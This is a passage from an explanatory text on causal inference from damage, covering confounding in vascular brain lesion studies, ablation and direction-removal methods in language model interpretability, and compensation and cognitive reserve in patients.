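At the clinic, the 20 patients with damage have lost 14 points on average. The 16 without damage all have Alzheimer's and have lost 20, so damage appears to reduce the loss by 6 points, when it actually adds 10. This selection bias arises because every patient who attends the clinic has at least one of the two conditions.

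The Singapore results are weak evidence of this. When Biesbroek and colleagues left out the 42 patients diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, the variance in executive functioning that total damage explained beyond age, sex and education rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. For the anterior thalamic radiation, it rose from 6.8% to 11.7%. Removing a source of unrelated variation could also have caused these increases. The larger group of clinics provides evidence against strong selection, which would tend to produce a negative correlation between vascular risk and amyloid, because the two had no significant correlation there.

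Other studies lose the sickest people. *Association between Subcortical Vascular Lesion Location and Cognition* (Biesbroek, Kuijf and colleagues, 2013) reports on Dutch patients with arterial disease who returned for a second examination after about four years. Only 61% of the survivors took part, and those who did had been younger at the start of the study than the full group, with less diabetes and fewer white matter lesions. The researchers then had to exclude 52 people whose severe impairments kept them from completing the tests, and 39 whose scans could not be aligned with the standard brain, mostly because of shrinkage or movement. Excluding people with both extensive damage and poor scores tends to make damage look less harmful.

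### What the cohort studies adjusted for

The main studies all took account of total damage, but they differed in what else they included:

| Study | Adjusted for | Associations that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Biesbroek and colleagues (2016), memory clinics | Age, sex and education, then either total damage and lacunes or shrinkage | Two tracts with executive functioning and speed; with memory, only until adjustment for shrinkage |
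| Biesbroek and colleagues (2013), arterial disease | Age, sex, education and reading ability, then total damage | None for white matter damage; two tracts for lacunes |
| Coenen and colleagues (2024), stroke | Total damage and hospital, then also age, sex, education and size of the stroke | Two of four tracts |

Lacunes are small cavities left by tiny strokes deep in the brain.

The largest study, *Strategic white matter hyperintensity locations for cognitive impairment* (2023), adjusted for total damage and brain shrinkage. Adjusting too much would only have made its effects look smaller. But amyloid may still explain some of the association with the forceps major, because shrinkage is only a rough measure of Alzheimer's disease.

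In Singapore, age, sex and education together explained 50% of the variance in speed and 31% in memory, far more than any measure of white matter damage did. Biesbroek and colleagues entered these variables first, so their results don't show how strong the association with each tract would have been without this adjustment. Because the variables explained so much more than the damage did, even a small error in adjusting for them could matter. In the model, scores fall by the same amount with each year of age. If decline speeds up in old age, some of the effect of age will remain in the estimates for the tracts.

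The Dutch study included a reading test. Reading ability tends to survive early dementia, so it gives an idea of how able people were before they became ill. Adjusting for it guards against the possibility that people who always had lower scores also develop more damage. After this adjustment, damage in the anterior thalamic radiation was still associated with worse executive functioning (coefficient −0.23). When the researchers added total damage and the presence of lacunes, the coefficient shrank to −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.25. The data were therefore compatible both with no effect of location and with an effect as large as the original one. Most of these patients had little damage and normal cognition, which makes an effect hard to detect.

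Coenen and colleagues used scores expressed relative to norms, then included age in their second analysis. For attention and executive functioning, age had a weight of only −0.007, probably because the norms had already removed most of its effect. The Lasso method may also have shrunk the weight.

### Younger patients with an inherited disease

CADASIL is an inherited disease of the brain's small vessels, caused by mutations in the NOTCH3 gene. It leads to lacunes and white matter damage in middle age, when Alzheimer's disease is very uncommon. Researchers can therefore study much the same kind of damage without most of what usually accompanies it in old age.

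Nikola Zieren, Marco Duering and colleagues (2011), in *Strategic role of frontal white matter tracts in vascular cognitive impairment*, studied 215 patients with CADASIL, whose mean age was 48, compared with 73 in Singapore. The researchers used scores from healthy people to correct each patient's test scores for age and education, then mapped the damage voxel by voxel. Slower processing was associated with white matter damage in several places, most of them in the anterior thalamic radiation, the forceps minor, the forceps major and the left corticospinal tract.

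They then used stepwise regression to select from measures of damage in the anterior thalamic radiation, the forceps minor and the whole brain. Both lacunes and white matter damage in the anterior thalamic radiation predicted speed (standardised coefficients of −0.277 and −0.258), while the volume of damage in the whole brain added nothing. When the researchers added shrinkage, age, sex and education as candidate predictors, shrinkage entered the model first, but the coefficient for white matter damage in the anterior thalamic radiation fell only to −0.213.

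This is good evidence that the link between that tract and slow processing isn't merely a by-product of old age or Alzheimer's disease. Shrinkage also mattered in CADASIL patients, who rarely have Alzheimer's, so much of their shrinkage probably comes from the vascular disease itself. Adjusting for shrinkage could therefore well be over-adjustment in older patients too. Poorer memory was associated with damage in the splenium, where older patients with amyloid have extra damage. Amyloid is unlikely to explain this in CADASIL, but the researchers advise caution because their patients' memory was relatively well preserved.

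Studying CADASIL doesn't rule out every other explanation. The mutation affects vessels throughout the brain, so damage in one tract may still be a sign of how far the disease has advanced elsewhere. All the speed tests also required patients to use their hands. Zieren and colleagues think this explains the association with the corticospinal tract, a motor pathway, and they regard it as a sign that the method works. But they had no separate test of hand function, so some of what they measured as slow thinking may have been slow movement. The Dutch researchers also point out that CADASIL affects different parts of the white matter from ordinary small vessel disease, especially the temporal lobes, so a map from one disease may not apply to the other.

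Two other studies of CADASIL support an effect of damage but add little about location. In *Minor gait impairment despite white matter damage in pure small vessel disease*, patients were slower than healthy people on cognitive tests, and those with more widespread white matter changes were slower still. Their walking was only slightly impaired. If older people with similar damage walk much worse, some of their difficulty presumably has another cause. *Reduced myelin contributes to cognitive impairment*, from 2025, measured myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Patients with less myelin in the white matter as a whole, or within the visible patches, had slower processing after adjustment for age, sex, education, total damage and several other measures. The association was not significant in either of the two individual tracts examined, although the sample was fairly small.

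### Following people over time

Researchers can also examine the same people twice. Subtracting the first visit from the second in the equation for the score gives

change in score = b × change in damage + c × change in age + change in everything else

Comparing each person's later results with their earlier ones removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as schooling or lifelong ability. If everyone returns after three years, everyone has aged by the same amount, so the amount of aging can't explain why some people changed more than others. But other diseases also progress in that time. An 80-year-old may also both decline faster and gain damage faster than a 60-year-old, so researchers still need to adjust for age at the start.

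The Rotterdam Scan Study followed older people in this way. According to Zieren and colleagues' summary, damage around the ventricles was associated with cognitive decline during follow-up, whereas damage further out, beneath the cortex, was not. This is evidence that location matters, though other studies have disagreed. But Menacher and colleagues found that damage around the ventricles is strongly tied to age, so the association could also reflect ageing, depending on how well the researchers accounted for people who were ageing faster than others.

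A second result from Rotterdam is harder to attribute to ageing. People with small strokes in the thalamus declined in memory, while those with small strokes elsewhere declined in psychomotor speed. Faster ageing in one group could explain why it declined more in both abilities, but not easily why each group declined in a different one. But these strokes were focal, so the result doesn't show that diffuse damage could produce such a contrast.

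Coenen and colleagues describe a smaller study of diffuse damage, in which Valdés Hernández and colleagues followed 118 stroke patients. Patients had worse cognition if their white matter damage grew most during the first year in certain places, including the external capsule. Growth is better evidence than the amount of damage at a single visit, because it excludes damage that was there all along. To show that the growth worsened cognition, researchers would also have to rule out a disease that caused both.

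### Comparisons within one person

The two sides of one brain are the same age. If damage in the left and right halves of a tract varies by the same amount and has the same correlation with age, the difference between them has no correlation with age at all:

covariance of (left − right) with age = r − r = 0

If an ability declined with damage on the left but not on the right, that would therefore be good evidence that the left side matters for that ability. But in most people, including those with CADASIL, the damage is so symmetrical that researchers have little difference between the sides to study.

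The effects of damage and age are easier to separate by comparing two tests taken by the same person. If age lowers both scores equally, subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of age. If age lowers one score by 0.5 and the other by 0.4, and damage has a correlation of 0.6 with age, the difference between the scores still shows a false effect of damage of (−0.5 + 0.4) × 0.6 = −0.06, compared with −0.30 for the first test alone. Subtraction reduces the influence of Alzheimer's disease only if the disease affects both abilities about equally, which is unlikely when one of the tests is for memory.

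*White matter hyperintensities at critical crossroads for executive function and verbal abilities* reports on 442 patients with small vessel disease but no dementia. They took several tests that required language, such as naming colours and listing words from a category, and a control task that measured processing speed without requiring speech. After adjusting for age, sex, education and total damage, the researchers found locations where damage was associated with worse scores on the language tests. A location linked to the language tests but not to the control task would be difficult to attribute to general slowing. Showing this requires testing directly whether the slope relating damage to scores differs between the language tests and the control task.

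## What exactly does ablating a unit or a direction measure?

Neither age nor the layout of the arteries can distort an ablation, because the researcher chooses the damage and compares the network with itself:

effect on input x = score of the intact network on x − score of the ablated network on x

The whole difference between the two scores comes from the intervention.

Ablating a component may do more than remove its contribution. Later layers need a number from every component, so the researcher has to supply a substitute, which has its own effects. A programming error can remove something other than the intended component, and even a correct ablation can damage abilities unrelated to the task.

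### What to put in the component's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual substitutes. If A(x) is the component's normal value on input x, the main options are:

| Method | Value that replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average of A over a set of inputs |
| Resample ablation | A(x′), where x′ is another input picked at random |
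| Counterfactual ablation | A(x′), where x′ is a version of x without the relevant information |
| Optimal ablation | The constant a* that changes the network's output least, on average |

Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's own proposal. Let M(x) be the intact network's output, M(x, a) its output with the component held at a, and L a measure of how much two outputs differ. Then

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the inputs x

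An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that a component outputs 4 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 6 when it is singular. The rest of the network turns this number, v, into a choice between "are" and "is", with log-odds of 3 × (5 − v) in favour of "are". The intact network then gives the right verb a probability of 95%. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and half the sentences are plural:

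| Substitute | Loss on plural sentences | Loss on singular sentences | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| Zero | 0.00 | 15.00 | 7.45 |
| Resample | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Mean or optimal (both are 5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Every substitute removes the same information, whether the subject is plural, but the component's measured importance varies more than tenfold depending on which substitute is used. In this network, a value of 0 acts as very strong evidence for a plural rather than as a neutral value, so the network gives "are" a probability close to 1 in every sentence.

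Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the misleading effect of the substitute "spoofing". Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component conveyed about the input, so any difference between their effects comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation always has the smallest effect of the four because it uses the constant that minimizes the effect. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, and the effect of a random substitute is an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the minimum.

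Li and Janson measured spoofing in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task in which it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of that of resample ablation and 33% of that of mean ablation. Roughly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect therefore came from the substitute rather than from the lost information. The substitute also changed which components seemed important. Counterfactual ablation, which usually disturbs the network little, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with optimal ablation but only 0.59 with zero ablation.

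Zero ablation is still right for some purposes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that setting a component's output to zero is equivalent to deleting it, because components only add to the running sum. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a constant. If a component adds nearly the same numbers for every input, and later layers depend on them, zero ablation will have a large effect and mean ablation almost none. Zero ablation then correctly shows what would happen without the component, even though the component contributes almost no information about the input.

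The choice of substitute value matters more in some experiments than in others. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined models that infer from examples that every sum should be one too high. When the researchers ablated certain heads, the models always gave the ordinary sum, whether the substitute was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each input. The choice made more difference in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which tested whether single ablations could identify known backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, single ablations scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means.

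Optimal ablation is a cautious way to show that a component matters, because it looks for the substitute that does the least harm. Showing that a component doesn't matter calls for looking for the substitute that does the most harm. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that an irrelevant part should be replaceable with any value it takes in normal operation, and that replacing it with its mean is a weaker test. The stricter method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a network's weight matrices into small parts and multiplies those it treats as unnecessary for an input by numbers between 0 and 1. It picks some of these numbers at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. If the output barely changes even then, that is much stronger evidence that the parts are unnecessary.

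### Removing a direction

The same choice arises when researchers ablate a direction. The formula given earlier, x − (x·d)d for a vector d of length one, sets the projection x·d to zero. If x = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the projection is 3 and the result is (0, 4). The corresponding mean ablation puts back the average projection, m:

x′ = x − (x·d)d + m × d

If the average is 2, the result is (2, 4). The length of d matters because with d = (2, 0), the first formula would give (3, 4) − 6 × (2, 0) = (−9, 4), which reverses the projection instead of removing it.

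Now suppose that d encodes whether the network treats a statement as true, with a projection of 3 for true and 1 for false. Zeroing the projection puts every statement below the usual value for a false one, so the network may classify them all as false. A researcher who tested only true statements would then see accuracy collapse, while one who tested only false statements might see no effect. Setting the projection to 2, midway between the usual values, favours neither classification.

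The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) removed a direction associated with the output language from a model that was answering mostly in Chinese. Removing it in early or middle layers left the share of Chinese at 0.89, while removing it in the last layer reduced the share to 0.18. The first result doesn't prove that the direction is unused in those layers, because later layers may have written the information back. In the last layer, removing the direction may only make Chinese tokens less likely, in which case we would learn little about how the model chose a language.

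Researchers can remove a direction at every layer so that later layers can't restore it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction associated with derailed responses from all 80 layers of a model. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23. This is a useful control because the random removal also affected the model, changing the wording of most responses.

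Removing random directions isn't always so harmless. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models with lesions that cause language errors. For nine lesions that imitated aphasia, removing the direction associated with the lesion undid the impairment every time, but at least one of three random directions did the same for eight of the nine. For another 54 lesions, removing the lesion's direction from the intact model also changed its answer in every case. These removals are therefore poor evidence that the lesions act through those directions.

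Removing several directions one after another can bring back part of an earlier one if they are not at right angles. Removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Suppose a researcher then removes (0.6, 0.8). The projection of (0, 4) on this second direction is 3.2, so the result is (0, 4) − 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.92, 1.44). The first entry is no longer zero, so the vector again has a component along the first direction.

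### States the network never reaches by itself

Zeroing a component often creates an off-distribution state, a combination of values that never occurs in normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when every substituted value is ordinary. Suppose a network's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Replacing the second number in (1, 0) with the second number from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. Resample ablation can produce such combinations because it replaces one component and leaves the rest unchanged.

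Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention produce unusual states in practice. Some of these states are harmless because the unusual part doesn't affect the next layer's output. Others activate what the researchers call hidden pathways, which are parts of a network that are inactive on all normal inputs.

Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs and three units. A unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and the network assigns an input to class A if the units' total output is positive. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄. This sum is zero or negative on all four normal inputs, so the unit outputs zero. They then took an input from class B, (0, 0, 1, 0), and added the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The network now chose class A, but the only active unit was the third, which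 plays no part in recognising real members of class A. The output alone would seem to confirm that the difference vector carries the class.

Ablation can activate the third unit. The third input, h₃, is 1 in every normal case, so it carries no information. Zeroing it in the class A input (1, 0, 1, 0) raises the third unit's output from 0 to 1 and the total from 0.25 to 1.25. Zero ablation would therefore make an uninformative input appear to affect the decision, whereas mean ablation would leave h₃ at 1 and change nothing. Grant and colleagues add that an intervention may look harmless in the contexts tested but change behaviour in others, and nobody can test every context. They say the harm depends on what the researcher wants to infer, so they don't conclude that results from unusual states are always wrong.

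### Five heads and a copying task

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) checked for several of these problems in one experiment. She zeroed each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, one at a time, while the model did a copying task. The prompt listed four words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to predict the fourth.

She first found a programming error in existing code. Each head in a layer writes its output into its own section of a list, and a matrix then mixes all the sections before the layer adds the result to the running sum. To ablate a head, the code zeroed a section after the mixing instead of before it. Suppose two heads output a and b, and the matrix turns these into (a + b, a − b). Ablating the first head correctly means setting a to 0, which gives (b, −b). Zeroing the first number after the mixing gives (0, a − b),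 which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

The faulty and correct versions gave almost unrelated measurements of the heads' importance (r = 0.057), and their top-five lists had no head in common. No one could have spotted the mistake from the faulty results alone, since they also formed a ranking with some large effects at the top. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again did not overlap.

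Huang then compared accuracy and log-probability as ways of scoring the model. The model got 99.5% of the copying problems right, but none of the additions she used as a control. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it couldn't show whether ablation made addition worse. On the copying task, it could miss damage that left the right word in first place. If the probability of the right word drops from 90% to 60%, accuracy doesn't change, but the logarithm of the probability falls by 0.41. She therefore used log-probability to measure the effects.

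Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found a real case of this when testing the model OLMoE on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ablating five heads that attend to the subject's name did not reduce accuracy, but it cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 in the model's raw scores.

Picking the heads with the largest effects and reporting those same effects would exaggerate their importance, because some heads rank highly by luck. Huang avoided this by choosing the top five heads on 100 copying problems and measuring their effects on another 100. She then compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers:

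| Heads | Average fall in log-probability | Middle 90% of the control sets |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set matched the selected heads (p = 0.001 for both comparisons). A fall of 0.412 reduces the probability of the right word by about a third. Ablating the selected heads therefore affects copying in a way that ablating arbitrary heads does not.

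The effect is less clearly specific to copying. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the selected heads and averaged 0.011 for random ones, but 7.8% of random sets had a difference at least as large as the selected heads (p = 0.078). In a single larger run that she had committed to in advance, with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274), though the selected heads still affected copying more than both matched controls did. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did show specificity (0.492 against 0.023, p = 0.001).

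A different control task might have given a clearer answer. GPT-2 small can't add, so a lower log-probability for the right sum may not reflect damage to any ability. Huang also used only zero ablation, which she recognises may have put the model into unusual states. She calculated the effect of each set of five heads by averaging the effects of ablating each head alone, so the results don't show what would happen if all five were ablated at once.

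She places her results on a ladder of causal claims, in which each step needs more evidence than the one before:

1. Correlation: the component's activity varies with the behaviour.
2. Decodability: one can read the relevant information from the component.
3. Intervention effect: changing the component changes the behaviour, by more than matched controls do and on new data.
4. Specific causal contribution: the component matters for this behaviour in particular.
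5. Mechanistic role: one knows what the component computes and how the network uses the result.

Huang puts the GPT-2 heads on the third step. A claim about what a component does, such as "these heads copy words", requires at least the fourth step and usually the fifth.

### Specific effects and general damage

Beating a matched control does not by itself get a component from the third step to the fourth. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They zeroed each circuit and calculated two quantities:

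necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

specificity gap = fall in accuracy without the task's own circuit − average fall without another task's circuit

The random components matched the circuit in number and type. When Li and Subramani used the more common of two methods to select circuits of attention heads and whole blocks of feed-forward neurons, necessity averaged 0.56. Removing a circuit therefore did far more harm than removing random components. But the specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own. Circuits for different tasks shared many feed-forward blocks, which the models seem to need for almost everything.

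Circuits made of individual neurons had a specificity gap of 29.4 points. This fits the finding by Han, Andreas and colleagues that ablating the neurons for one domain mostly spares the others. However, Li and Subramani found that few of the neurons in these circuits recurred across examples of the same task. They reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation, so the choice of replacement value doesn't explain the lack of specificity.

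A component's position in the network can also affect how it compares with random ones. Xu ablated sets of five heads in a task that involved continuing sequences such as days or months. In OLMo 1B, the selected heads were in the first layer, and removing them reduced accuracy by 81 points. Removing other heads from the same layer reduced it by 57.5 points on average. Comparing the selected heads with random heads from the whole network would probably have made them seem much more distinctive. In another task, which required giving a year later than the one provided, removing five selected heads from Pythia 1B reduced accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads from the same layers had no effect.

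General damage is especially hard to rule out when an ablation ruins the model. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used six language models to predict brain activity in 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They then zeroed about 1% of each model's weights, choosing those that were important in all three languages. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%, and they took this as evidence that the models and the brain share processing common to all three languages.

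In one of the models, however, perplexity rose from 6.75 to 3.79 million. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model guesses evenly among a number of options, its perplexity equals that number. This model has roughly 150,000 tokens to choose from, so after the lesion it did far worse than it would have by giving every token the same probability. Misleading internal states can explain this more easily than lost information can, because they can make a model confident in wrong answers. Almost any use of such a model would suffer, including predicting brain activity.

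Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Removing the same number of random weights harmed the predictions less than their lesion did, but this control didn't match the lesion's amount of damage. They suggest varying the size of the lesion and comparing it with other lesions that impair language modelling equally. Their smaller lesions, which targeted one language at a time, are better evidence for a specific effect. In the model they describe in detail, each of these lesions did the most harm to predictions for native speakers of the targeted language.

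*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a control matched on damage, although it adds directions instead of removing them. It compares each chosen direction with random ones scaled to disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. The chosen directions changed the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the random ones had almost no effect. An ablation study could do the same by adjusting random ablations until they harm the model's performance on unrelated text as much as the ablation of interest does.

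### Components that matter only together

Ablating components one at a time can also underestimate what they do. When two parts are interchangeable, as in the earlier example, removing either one may have no effect, even though removing both makes the system fail. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer transformers to sort numbers, then examined components that seemed unimportant when ablated one at a time. Removing one of them reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together reduced it by 43.8. In the most extreme of the ten models, removing one component slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

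Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times what the single removals predict. This overstates the gap, because it compares the effect of removing several components with the average effect of removing one. The models averaged about 3.5 attention heads of this kind. If the joint ablations covered all of them, the single effects would add up to about 11 points, and the joint effect would be four times that sum.

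Redundancy is one explanation, but the same pattern can appear without it when the measure is accuracy. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and each of two components adds 2 points to that lead. Removing one component leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right. Removing both puts the right answer 1 point behind. Neither component makes up for the loss of the other, yet only removing both changes accuracy. A continuous measure, such as the size of the lead, would distinguish this case from true redundancy, in which removing one component would hardly change the lead.

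Xu's results for Pythia 1B include such a measure. Removing one group of five heads raised accuracy on sentences like the one about Mary and John by 7 points, and removing another group reduced it by 33. Removing both groups reduced accuracy by 53 points, more than the 26 expected from adding the two effects. The right name had led the wrong one by 4.00 on average, but with both groups removed it trailed by 0.47. Single effects can be too small because of this kind of redundancy, but also because later components may offset an ablation within the same computation (self-repair).

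### Paths that disappear with the component

Removing a component can also cut a path that merely runs through it, much as the operation on H.M. cut fibres running to distant areas. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) demonstrates this in convolutional networks, which calculate the output at each position in a sequence from a limited window around it. Some blocks widen this window. A researcher might remove those blocks and measure the loss of accuracy to see how much the wider window helps.

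But many blocks also contain a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers in a suitable range. In some networks it uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the whole sequence:

new value at position t = (old value at t − μ) / σ

Because μ and σ depend on every position, normalisation gives each position information about the whole sequence, however narrow the window is. Removing a block also removes its normalisation, so the effect attributed to the wider window includes the effect of losing the normalisation.

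Tian measured the error by also training networks without these blocks from the start. On simulated genetic data, removing the blocks from a trained network reduced accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, whereas networks trained without them did only 4.2 points worse than the full network, a ratio of 8.3. On real human genomes the ratio was 16.1. Networks trained from the start can adapt to the missing blocks, so some difference is to be expected. To isolate the effect of normalisation, Tian changed only that step:

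| Normalisation | Loss from ablation | Loss when trained without the blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 points | 37.4 points | 1.1 |
| Separate for each position | 43.7 points | 37.4 points | 1.2 |
| Across the sequence | 41.7 points | 4.2 points | 9.8 |

The loss from ablation is almost the same in all three rows, but the third has a different explanation. In the first two, the networks needed the wider window. In the third, they could get most of the same information through normalisation, and the ablation result did not show this.

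Transformers usually normalise each token separately, so they don't have this particular path between positions. Their normalisation can still spread the effect of an ablation among the numbers for one token. Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher first zeroes the 3, the length becomes 4 and the result is (0, 1). The second number rises from 0.8 to 1, although the researcher changed only the first. Dividing by the original length of 5 would have kept it at 0.8.

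## What does compensation hide, in brains and in networks?

A patient who loses a brain region and still passes a test may never have needed that region, or the rest of the brain may have made up for the loss, which neuropsychologists call compensation. The counterpart in language models is self-repair, in which later components offset part of an ablation's effect. Either process can make an important part look unimportant, but the two work very differently.

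### Several ways to do one task

Most people can lift a cup with either hand, so someone who injures one hand can still use the other. Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that parts with different structures can do the same job. According to *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, people often confuse degeneracy with redundancy, which here would mean using both hands when one is enough.

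A person can read a familiar word aloud by applying rules that link letters to sounds, or by recognising the whole word. *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* explains that how much someone relies on each route depends on teaching, practice and skill. A lesion that disables one route could therefore leave one person unable to read the word aloud but hardly slow another, and a voxel map would average over these two people.

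Cathy Price and Karl Friston brought degeneracy, the capacity of different systems to do the same task, into the debate about lesions in 2002. Researchers had hoped that lesions would identify the regions necessary for a task and that imaging would identify the regions sufficient for it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how degeneracy undermined this hope and led the field to consider that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for any behaviour. If a person has two such systems, losing one doesn't abolish the ability, and a scan of a healthy person may show only the system that this person happens to use. This seems to happen with memory. *A Computational Neural Model for Mapping Degenerate Neural Architectures* cites experiments in which separate memory systems could support the same task, so one might take over when damage compromises the other.

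This resembles the earlier example of two interchangeable parts, except that the second part in that example could do the job at once, whereas a brain may need months to make the switch.

### Loss of function far from the lesion

Soon after a stroke, regions that the stroke did not touch may stop working properly. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this diaschisis in the early twentieth century. It happens when a lesion cuts an intact region off from signals it normally receives, which reduces the region's activity, blood flow or metabolism. In one study of 55 patients with a stroke in the upper part of the brain, 58% had reduced blood flow in the cerebellum, according to *Fronto–Cerebellar Diaschisis and Cognitive Dysfunction after Pontine Stroke*. Estimates vary widely between studies, partly because researchers scan patients at different times and define reduced flow differently.

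Von Monakow thought that patients with less severe lesions recover some abilities simply because diaschisis wears off. In such cases, the intact regions resume their usual work without taking over from the damaged one. But diaschisis can last. *Compensatory Relearning Following Stroke*, a review of rodent research, describes an experiment in which the affected cortex was still about 13 times as large as the dead tissue at the chronic stage.

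The deficit that a researcher measures is therefore a sum:

measured deficit = loss from the damaged part + loss at a distance − compensation

Only the first term is direct evidence of what the damaged part did. A test in the first days overstates it, because diaschisis is at its worst and compensation has barely begun. A test a year later may understate it, because the patient has had time to adapt. No single test date avoids both errors. The changes in the brain also depend on the date. *Macro-connectomics and microstructure predict dynamic plasticity patterns in the non-human primate brain* reports that both structure and activity differed greatly between the early and late stages in animals scanned repeatedly for a year after precise lesions of the hippocampus.

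The neurologist Kurt Goldstein doubted that anyone could fully separate the direct effects of damage from the reaction of the whole organism. In his view, as *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* summarises it, the two combine into something new.

### Slow and sudden damage

A stroke kills tissue within hours, while a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour, may spread for years before anyone notices. In 2007 Michel Desmurget, François Bonnetblanc and Hugues Duffau pointed out that patients with low-grade gliomas tend to have fewer deficits than patients with strokes. The usual explanation is that gradual damage gives other regions time to take over. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* reports that the brain recruits distant regions in both hemispheres much more efficiently in response to slow tumours than to sudden lesions. In one patient with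 a slow tumour in the motor cortex, the area controlling movement had shifted backwards across the central sulcus, the groove that normally marks its rear edge.

Such shifts may be common. Kong, Gibb and colleagues (2020), in *Plasticity of the Primary Motor Cortex in Patients with Primary Brain Tumors*, repeatedly scanned 13 patients and found some reorganisation of the motor cortex in 12. They suggest that neurons near the damage may take on the lost function, or that existing but inactive pathways may come into use. The study can't establish which of the two matters more, because it had only 13 patients and their tumours differed in location and growth rate.

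Comparing tumours with strokes doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the two also tend to occur in different places and at different ages. A glioma can infiltrate tissue that still works, so a scan may overstate how much the patient has lost. Comparing fast-growing tumours with slow-growing ones is fairer. The fast-growing ones cause more deficits, according to *Role of Functional Imaging Techniques to Assess Motor and Language Cortical Plasticity*, although they also do more damage.

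White matter hyperintensities usually build up over years, so the brain has time to adapt, as it does with slow-growing tumours. But they mostly affect old people, and age is one of the main factors that limit recovery, so the net effect is hard to predict.

### Cognitive reserve

People with equally damaged brains can differ greatly in how well they think. In the late 1980s Robert Katzman and colleagues published post-mortem findings on 137 nursing home residents, and work of this kind identified people who had kept their mental abilities despite many Alzheimer's plaques. Yaakov Stern later developed the idea of cognitive reserve to explain such differences. Cognitive reserve is the ability to cope with damage by using existing strategies more efficiently or by switching to others. *Leisure Activities*, a 2026 review, distinguishes it from brain reserve, which is physical capacity, such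 as the number of neurons.

A simple version of the idea treats reserve as a buffer:

points lost = damage − reserve, or 0 if the reserve is larger

With 30 units of damage, someone with a reserve of 20 loses 10 points and someone with a reserve of 40 loses none. A researcher who tested only the second person would conclude that the damage was harmless.

Stern also observed that people with more education tend to develop dementia later but then decline faster (*Cognitive Reserve and Related Constructs*). The simple buffer explains the delay but not the faster decline, because once the reserve runs out, each further unit of damage lowers everyone's score by one point. Explaining the faster decline requires also assuming that the damage is accelerating by then, or that the compensation itself is breaking down.

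The evidence for reserve is mostly indirect, because researchers can't observe it and must infer it from proxies such as education, occupation and bilingualism, which also correlate with income and health. The 100-plus Study in the Netherlands recruited cognitively healthy centenarians, and post-mortem examinations found varying amounts of Alzheimer's pathology that had no association with their cognitive performance (*Are Brain and Cognitive Reserve Shaped by Early Life Circumstances?*). This is good evidence that some people tolerate such pathology but poor evidence of how many do, because the study excluded anyone the pathology had already impaired.

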